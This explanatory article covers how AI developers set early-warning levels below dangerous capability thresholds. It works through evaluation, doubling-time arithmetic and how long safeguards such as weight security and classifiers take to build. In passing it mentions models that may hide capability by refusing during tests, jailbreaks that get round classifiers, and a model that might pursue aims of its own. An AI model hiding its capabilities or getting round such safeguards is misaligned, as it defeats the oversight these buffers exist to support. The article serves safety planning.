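# Early-warning buffers below dangerous AI capability thresholds

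## What an early-warning buffer is

An early-warning buffer is the gap an AI developer leaves between a warning level of model capability and a higher capability threshold. At the warning level, the developer starts preparing specified safeguards. At the threshold, the developer judges the model's risk unacceptable without those safeguards in place. A car's low-fuel light works similarly, coming on while the tank still holds enough fuel to reach a filling station.

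Leading AI companies have written buffers of this kind into their safety policies since 2023 to guard against severe dangers. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in 2025. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the most common dangers as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

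Developers assess a model through dangerous-capability evaluations, in which researchers give it tasks relevant to a possible catastrophe and score the results. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished these from alignment evaluations, which examine a model's propensity, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Their rule of thumb explains why warnings are usually based on capability: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims of its own.

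The tasks stand in for the dangerous activities themselves. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a bioweapon, so evaluators might ask the model multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes three other formats: open-ended questions marked by a person, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, and "uplift" trials, which measure how much better people do at a hard task with the model's help. A poor score counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability, and an evaluation that clears a model in this way is called a rule-out test.

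A poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, software tools, extra training (fine-tuning) or more computing time per answer. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse during the test, even though it has the knowledge and someone who stole it could train it to stop refusing. The DeepMind researchers cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what a determined user could get from the same model. The researchers regard how much effort to put into elicitation as an open question.

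### Capability thresholds and the risks behind them

Most capability thresholds are described in words, without numbers. One that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that wording and marks Anthropic down because the company quantified only one threshold, on AI research. Unless a threshold is placed on a scale, it is hard to say how far below it a buffer should begin. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a remedy, which is to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation and to write tasks both at the critical level and within a margin of it.

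The limit is set on capability, even though the concern is harm, because a model's capabilities can at least be tested, while nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely it is to cause a given harm. Other industries limit harm directly. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this kind of limit a risk threshold and prefer it in principle. One possible AI version they give is a cap on how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

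Koessler and colleagues propose using capability thresholds as a proxy for risk thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, the main basis for everyday decisions. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a cruder proxy but is easy to measure early, so they would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

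A capability threshold doesn't account for how many malicious people have access to the capability or how well society has prepared its defences, though both affect how dangerous the capability is. Koessler and colleagues also thought that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. For the buffer, a threshold that is too high is more worrying. Developers measure the warning level downwards from the threshold, so the warning would come late by the same amount.

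### Why a threshold alone comes too late

A hypothetical company worries about one capability, planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and has a test for it, scored out of 100. Its experts judge that a model scoring 80 would give an amateur real help, so the company sets its capability threshold at 80. A model at that level needs a filter that catches dangerous conversations and stronger protection for its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. These safeguards take five months to build. The company tests every three months, and scores have been rising by four points a month.

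Suppose the company acts only at 80. At the start of January its newest model scores 78, so the company does nothing. Two weeks later, further training pushes the model past 80, but nobody knows until it scores 90 on the April test. The company then starts work on the safeguards and finishes in September. By then it has spent seven and a half months holding a model above 80 without the safeguards it had itself judged necessary at that level.

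It could stop training in April and keep the model off the market, but gaining five months this way would be expensive and would not deal with theft. In an example from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a model raises the risk from bioweapons. Monitoring and restrictions on use can wait until that model is released, but information security strong enough to prevent theft has to exist before it is safe to build the model. Work on that kind of safeguard therefore has to start before a model reaches the threshold.

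If the company instead sets a warning level of 48, the worst case is that the January model scores 47, one point short, and the company does nothing. The April test gives 59, and work on safeguards starts. By September the score is 79 and the safeguards are working. The buffer of 32 points equals eight months of progress at four points a month. Three of those months cover the assessment interval (the time between two full tests), and five cover the lead time (the time from a warning until adequate safeguards are working).

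That calculation leaves out the elicitation gap. If a determined user could get ten points more out of the model than the company's testers did, the model actually passed 80 in late June, more than two months before the safeguards were ready. The calculation also depends on progress being steady.

Real developers face the same constraints. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) explained that models come in discrete sizes, that testing them during training takes effort, and that serious tests may be slow because they probably need fine-tuning. A developer that intends to stop before a threshold may therefore overshoot it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, adds that severe risks such as biological weapons "may take significant resources and lead-time to address in advance of deployment".

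### From a warning to working safeguards

A warning leads to a closer assessment, because it does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. After the invented company sees its score of 59, specialists look at the model's answers, repeat the test with stronger elicitation and judge how near the model is to the dangerous capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes this step after a model reaches an "alert threshold", its term for a warning level, with experts from inside and outside the company as needed. The assessment is then used to develop a response plan. Most such plans centre on safeguards, but if the model is found to be far from danger and the risk is still acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

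Anthropic described the possible responses in more detail in 2023. If the next level of security was already in place, the company would make sure it was active and continue training. If not, it would pause training and analyse the model. If the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, the company would develop new tests. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the security measures were ready. If the model was already past that level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and call in senior executives to consider deleting them.

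With that last branch, Anthropic acknowledged that a buffer can fail. It also planned what to do if it found that it had under-tested a model already on sale. It would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because the buffer also left room for testing errors, Anthropic expected that it usually wouldn't have to withdraw the model altogether.

When the sequence works, the safeguards are running before the model reaches the capability threshold, so crossing it changes little about how the developer handles the model. The invented company has its safeguards running in September, when its model is one point below the threshold.

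Setting the warning level lower would give more time but also cause more false alarms. In 2023, METR was unsure whether anyone could build measures that reliably catch early signs "while not constantly sounding false alarms". Each false alarm takes up expert time and may lead to a pause in training, and after several, staff may take the next warning less seriously.

### Units for the distance

The invented company measured its buffer in points on a test. A buffer can also be measured in months before the developer expects a model to reach the threshold. Two other units need more explanation.

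Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, a run of the same size as before counts as twice the effective compute. Anthropic proposed to track it through general measures of capability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The company set its first buffer at a six-fold increase in effective compute. A developer can plan a training run in these units before it begins, but they reflect general capability, and skill at one dangerous task may not rise at the same rate.

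A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. A developer worried about autonomous hacking might set its threshold at a time horizon of one week and its warning level at one day.

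### What a buffer is not

A developer with two thresholds for the same danger still needs a warning level below the lower one to show when the first danger is near. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. As METR quotes the 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them even during development. A developer can reasonably treat High as notice of Critical, but High also marks a danger in its own right and calls for protection, not just preparation. The same is true of the Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 for significant risks short of its main thresholds.

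Frequent testing is not a buffer. A company that tested every day but acted only at the threshold would learn of the danger within a day, then wait months for its safeguards to be ready. Testing more often reduces the margin a developer needs, but that margin must still cover the time it takes to prepare safeguards.

"Safety margin" can also mean a safeguard stronger than the threat seems to require, such as protecting model weights against foreign intelligence services when the threshold calls only for defence against criminals. This kind of margin protects against underestimating the attacker, but not against finishing the safeguard too late. Because stronger safeguards may take longer to build, it can increase the need for early warning.

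A buffer can also separate a duty to report from a duty to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government-led effort to build very powerful AI might work, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt development or deployment. As with other buffers, the purpose is for someone with authority to hear about the problem before a decision is needed.

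### Origins in 2023 and the main policies

The idea developed in two steps during 2023. In May, Shevlane and 20 co-authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes proposed that developers study weaker models for early signs of danger before a large training run. These could be earlier models or small experimental ones made in preparation for the large run. Developers would use the results to forecast what the planned model could do, then test again at regular intervals during training. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying or pausing the run.

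This left open which result should lead to which action. Responsible scaling policies answer that question with if-then commitments. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train stronger ones until certain safeguards exist. Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, with first suggesting these policies. ARC Evals wanted every such policy to include procedures for catching early warning signs promptly, so that safeguards would stay ahead of dangerous capabilities.

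Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It tied dangerous capabilities to graded sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI followed later in 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it tracks a short list of dangers and ties safeguards to thresholds for each.

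Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in severe harm. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a CCL. METR found that, by December 2025, nine of the twelve published company policies contained capability thresholds.

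## How much a model can improve before the next test

The invented company's model gained four points a month, or twelve points over the three months between tests. More often, researchers who track real models find that capability doubles at fairly regular intervals. In that case, a company has to calculate its buffer in doublings instead of points.

Suppose capability doubles every d months and a developer runs full tests every D months. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) between tests. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. For the developer's best model to still be below the capability threshold at the next test, the warning level can be no higher than the threshold divided by 2^(D/d).

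If the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours and tests run every six months, the warning level has to be four hours or less when time horizons double every six months. If they double every three months, it has to be two hours or less. These figures cover only growth between tests, so the warning level needs further margin for the lead time and the elicitation gap.

The margin depends only on the ratio of D to d, so a developer whose models start improving twice as fast can keep the same margin by testing twice as often.

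### Which doubling time to use

The best-known figures for d come from METR, which estimates models' 50 per cent time horizons on software and research tasks. In the first dataset, from March 2025, those horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks instead of 170, including about twice as many that take people eight hours or more. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, though METR kept its old values for the three earliest models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

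The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, made its own estimate from METR's data. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models' 80 per cent time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if the data include Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50 and 80 per cent as very similar, so it is reasonable to compare doubling times at the two levels.

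| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Highest warning level for an eight-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first dataset | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 1.8 times | 4.4 hours |
| METR, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 3.0 hours |
| AISI, from METR's data | since late 2024 | 4 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 hours |
| METR, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 times | 1.9 hours |

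Which row a developer uses could determine whether a warning comes in time. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Suppose a developer had such a model, an eight-hour threshold and a warning level of 4.4 hours, based on the seven-month doubling time. The model would have fallen just short of the warning level. If horizons were actually doubling every four months, the developer's best model six months later would have had a horizon of about eleven hours.

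The seven-month figure averages over years of slower progress, which makes it a poor guide to the next six months. The 89-day figure is closer to the current pace but is based on fewer models. METR's new data cover only 14 models, 11 of which set a record when they came out.

Some of the apparent speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. But the old tasks also show a speed-up, with a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

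Estimates of doubling times are more robust than estimates of time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A consistent error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the rate of growth, which is reassuring for the growth formula. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time. Even a 10 per cent error matters, because shortening a doubling time of 89 days by that much raises six months' growth from 4.2 times to 4.9.

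*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results from METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### AISI's estimates for cyberattacks

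AISI also measures time horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024.

A developer that used the first growth rate to set a six-month margin would have allowed for capability to grow about 1.7 times. At the second rate, capability grows about 2.4 times in six months, so the margin would have run out after three and a half months. For the remaining two and a half months, a model could have been past the threshold without the developer knowing.

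The revised figure soon looked too slow as well. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The institute had tested its estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time always stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the estimate described past models well, but it could not show whether the next ones would follow the same trend.

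It is hard to say how far above the trend the two models were, because they could solve nearly all the difficult tasks in the suite. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had limited the computing available for each task because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon.

AISI's results also show why a developer should not set the interval between assessments by its product releases. The institute tested Mythos Preview and later tested a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that tested only when it launched a model with a new name would have missed that improvement.

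### Points and doublings

How much a model must improve to close a fifteen-point margin on a test depends on the threshold. Suppose each doubling of capability triples a model's odds of success on the test. A model that starts at 10 per cent will score 25 per cent after one doubling, then 50, 75 and 90 after the next three. A model fifteen points below a threshold of 90 therefore needs a full doubling to reach it, but a model fifteen points below a threshold of 75 needs less than two-thirds of one. If capability doubles every four months, the first model will reach its threshold in four months and the second in about two and a half.

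Scores can also go from the bottom of the scale to the top from one model to the next. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models had to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A developer using this test would have had no intermediate score to act on, wherever it had set the warning level.

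The result does not show that these models could break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than the designers intended. A single very hard task may also give little warning, because a model can fail it completely until shortly before it can solve it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how some developers try to get earlier signals by using tasks of graded difficulty or giving partial credit for progress on a hard task.

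Some scales avoid the problem of unequal points. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the research group Epoch AI's general score for AI models. Naam describes a rule of thumb that each doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon corresponds to about five points on the index. If the rule holds, a ten-point margin allows for roughly fourfold growth in the time horizon anywhere on the scale.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no scale measures AI capability in equal units, as degrees Celsius measure temperature. If he is right, even a doubling of the time horizon may mean a small gain in one dangerous skill and a large gain in another. The formula would still give the margin needed on the test's own scale, but the developer would have to judge separately how much a given change on that scale affects the danger.

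### Why the faster estimates matter most

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over six months, that means growth by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3, with a central estimate of 2.6. If the true rate is as likely to be above the central estimate as below it, a developer that plans for 2.6 will have too small a margin about half the time.

Underestimating growth is the more serious error because it may leave the developer with a dangerous model and no adequate protection, whereas overestimating growth means preparing safeguards some months early. A developer that wants its buffer to work in most cases therefore has to plan for the shortest doubling time it considers plausible.

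Averaging doubling times also understates growth. If a developer thinks doubling times of three months and seven months are equally likely, the average of five months implies that capability grows 2.3 times between tests six months apart. But it would grow 4 times in the fast case and 1.8 times in the slow one, an average of 2.9. Even a margin of 2.9 would be too small in the fast case. The gap between the two cases widens quickly as the time between tests increases, with growth over a year of 16 times in the fast case and 3.3 times in the slow one.

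Growth could be faster than the fast end of METR's interval. The interval reflects how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, and it does not account for progress speeding up. METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days, which is shorter than the low end of the interval for models since 2023.

### The charge that growth outruns margins

Developers can estimate growth only from models that already exist. If progress keeps speeding up, a margin based on those models will be too small when the next ones arrive. METR's doubling times were already falling before its January 2026 update. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A margin meant to last six months at the historical rate would have lasted less than four months at the 2025 rate.

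The speed-up in cyberattack capabilities appears to be continuing, and AISI has found no evidence that it will slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

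A single developer may also be improving faster than the published trend, which follows the best public models from all companies. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Unreleased models can widen the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and little other change in pace. He sees a clear acceleration once he includes Anthropic's internal models. METR put the company's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A developer setting a buffer would do better to measure how fast its own models are improving, including those it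 has not released.

Some evidence also suggests that the fastest estimates exaggerate growth outside a few fields. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes it easier to train models. Progress may be slower elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A doubling time based on software tasks may therefore be too short for a threshold that depends on laboratory skill or scientific judgement.

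Naam goes further, arguing that benchmark trends are misleading even for software work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

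How much this matters for a buffer depends on what the threshold measures. If a company sets its warning level and its threshold as scores on the same test, growth in scores determines how soon a model gets from one to the other, even if the model does worse in a real workplace. If the threshold describes what a model can do in practice, benchmark growth may make the threshold look closer than it is. Naam's figures come from work inside AI companies, so they are most relevant to thresholds for automating AI research and less relevant to thresholds for attacks on poorly defended networks.

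### Testing more often or warning earlier

Google DeepMind's framework addresses this criticism directly. The company designs its alert thresholds to show when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment, which is the gap the growth formula measures. If progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate, Google DeepMind may run its early-warning tests more often or change the alert threshold.

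With an 89-day doubling time, testing every three months would reduce growth between tests from 4.2 times to about 2 times, and testing monthly would reduce it to about 1.3 times. Monthly tests may be practical for some dangers, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish a set of mostly automated benchmarks within days. For a model near a threshold, tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. But uplift trials built around a simulated attack may be too expensive to repeat for every model.

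Developers can also use quick tests to decide when to run the slower ones. The forum describes "leading indicators", such as benchmark scores, that developers track during training. An unusual jump leads to a fuller assessment. The time between full assessments then depends on how much the model has improved, so it shortens when progress speeds up. The method only works if the quick tests pick up the dangerous skill. The forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given rise in a benchmark score means for real-world capability.

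*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind for relying on this kind of trigger. The company said it would test again if a model showed meaningful new capabilities, but a jump may already be too large for safeguards to catch up by the time the company notices it. The assessment gave Google DeepMind 10 per cent for evaluation frequency, partly because it had not explained how large its safety buffer was or what determined how often it tested. The April 2026 framework's description of the process still gives no number for either.

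A fixed maximum interval would partly answer the criticism, since the company would test even if it had noticed nothing. The company could still run quick tests in between. Lowering the warning level is simpler, but a developer has to do it before capabilities jump. AISI took three months to revise its first cyber estimate, and new models then exceeded the revised estimate too.

A warning level can also be too low to be useful. In the earlier example, a developer with an eight-hour threshold missed its warning because its model's four-hour horizon was below the 4.4-hour warning level. If the developer had planned for an 89-day doubling time, the warning level would have been 1.9 hours. The model would already have passed it, and the developer would have had to start preparing its safeguards immediately.

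## How long safeguards take to build

After a warning, a developer still has to build its safeguards, check that they work and approve them. If the model reaches the capability threshold before this work is done, the warning came too late, even if the test behind it was accurate. The developer's models keep improving during this lead time, L, as well as during the assessment interval, D, so the growth formula has to cover both. Capability grows by a factor of 2^((D+L)/d) over that time, where d is the doubling time, so the warning level can be no higher than the threshold divided by that factor.

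In the earlier example, the threshold is eight hours, tests run every six months and the doubling time is four months. The warning level could be 2.8 hours if it only had to cover growth between tests. If the safeguards take another six months to build, the full twelve months contain three doublings and the warning level drops to one hour. If they take two years, it drops to less than three minutes.

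Even a developer that tested continuously would need to set its warning level at a time horizon of seven and a half minutes to allow for a two-year lead time. If the developer plans for six months and the work takes nine, its best model could have a time horizon of about 13 hours by the time the safeguards are ready.

### Protecting model weights

Safeguards against the theft of a model's weights are among the slowest to build. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report.

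| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern cloud platforms, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for all access to weights, two independent layers of security |
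| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures from the levels below it. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A year earlier, RAND had concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it, and that some of the work might take years.

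The slowest essential measure sets the lead time for reaching a security level, because a company cannot get there early by doing extra work on the easy measures. As RAND points out, better defences against malicious code do not compensate for poor control over who enters the building.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from AI companies, has tried to identify which safeguards take a long time to build. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attacks by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which they think requires starting now on buildings, hardware and specialist staff. For example, security features in AI chips take years to develop, and companies have to tell the manufacturer what they need while the chip is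 still being designed.

Some safeguards depend on research that has no predictable finishing date. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but current methods cannot reliably catch sophisticated ones. They call for investment in research and acknowledge that it may never produce a sufficient breakthrough.

Other work depends on governments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot provide the counterintelligence and physical isolation that SL5 requires. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research ideas from the most capable states might require government support and years of preparation. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a two-to-three-year government programme, including secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

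RAND's experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Estimates of lead time at these levels are uncertain because the work is hard to schedule and experts disagree about what would count as finishing it.

### Classifiers, testing and approval

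Safeguards against misuse are mostly software, but a first set can still take more than a year. Anthropic adopted its graded safety levels in September 2023 and was still building the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse in October 2024. It planned four layers:

- controls on who could use the model with which safeguards
- classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers as they pass
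- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks, the tricks that users find to get round the safeguards

Those thirteen months may overstate the lead time, because Anthropic's models were still under the lower ASL-2 standard and the company had less reason to hurry.

Updating a classifier seems to be much quicker. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes tests of three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. The tests were based on bug bounties, which paid outsiders to find ways round the safeguards and ran from April to September 2026. Anthropic compared the outsiders' best attempts with those of an automated system it had built. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

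Anthropic ran and judged this comparison itself, using only eight questions, so the result may not carry over to other safeguards. But if it does, testing will soon account for little of the lead time for software. Construction and chip design are unlikely to speed up as much, which would widen the gap between the fastest and slowest safeguards.

Independent review takes longer than an automated test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review of some Risk Reports, the company's regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, so the review doesn't delay their decision but may come too late to change it. Anthropic is trying to have reviewers finish before the board considers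 the report, which could add about a month to the process.

Approval can involve more people when the risk is high. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

A company can also save time by letting staff use a new model before testing ends. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier targets, says that the Responsible Scaling Officer will usually allow temporary internal use of a new model before staff finish auditing its behaviour. However, staff may then be using the model for some time before the company knows whether it is safe.

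### How Anthropic's dated goals have fared

Anthropic's roadmap offers some evidence of how well a company can predict its own lead times. Anthropic published the first goals in February 2026 and has since recorded what happened to each one.

| Goal | Original target | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new dated goal followed |
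| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| List what an isolated research network would need | 15 May 2026 | Target moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Prototype to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Wider checks that models follow Anthropic's principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated testing that outperforms bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
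| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

Anthropic finished most of the reports and software prototypes on time or early, but the isolated-network project ran four and a half months late because the company moved resources to its broader security improvements. Lead times can therefore depend on one another. If a company needs several safeguards after a single warning, the same engineers may have to build them one after another.

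These results are weak evidence of how long the largest projects will take. The goal for isolated networks was only to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. Anthropic went further and built prototypes, but it put little work into the physical security that a real network would need. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

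Anthropic also sets, changes and grades the goals itself, and it calls them public goals, not commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doesn't object to that distinction in principle, but he argues that what the company calls commitments hardly bind it either. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them, and the archive lets readers check the original wording.

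Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends that the whole industry have security roughly equivalent to SL4 for models that capable. Its own deadline for broad security improvements is July 2027, several months after the earliest date it gives for such models. The company hopes to finish ahead of schedule, and the models may arrive later than early 2027, but a developer that wants its buffer to hold has to plan for the earliest date.

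### A separate warning for each safeguard

A classifier update and a new data centre need different warning levels. The next table uses the same eight-hour threshold, six-month assessment interval and four-month doubling time. Its lead times are illustrative, except for the six-month lead time, which is the task force's target for switching on SL5 once the slow preparation is complete.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Highest warning level |
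|---|---|---|
| Update to an existing classifier | 1 month | 2.4 hours |
| First set of classifiers and monitoring | 12 months | 21 minutes |
| SL5, starting from nothing | 24 months | 2.7 minutes |
| SL5, with slow preparation complete | 6 months | 1 hour |

It makes more sense to give each safeguard its own warning level than to use one level for all of them. A developer that used the lowest level for everything would start work on classifiers years too early, before it knew which misuse to expect or how attackers would try to get round them. If it used the highest level for everything, the data centre would be ready far too late. Anthropic considers a similar approach for automated research, in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards.

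Even a separate warning level may not help with the safeguards that take longest to build. A model that can manage only three-minute tasks offers little evidence about how later models will perform on eight-hour tasks, so the developer would be relying on a forecast.

### Building before the warning

A developer can avoid this problem by working on slow safeguards continuously instead of waiting for a warning. RAND normally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. But it advises a company that must move up several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start on them in parallel.

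The SL5 Task Force wants companies to complete the slow preparation in advance so that they can switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. In the example, this raises the warning level from under three minutes to one hour. IFP also proposes small, secure facilities that could house a model in an emergency if its developer discovered only after training that it needed such protection.

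IFP argues that preparing in this way need not slow AI progress, since most of the inconvenience to companies would come only when they turned the protection on. But someone still has to pay for facilities that may go unused. *AI Security Priorities* explains that companies may be reluctant because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public. A company that invests heavily may also fall behind competitors that do not.

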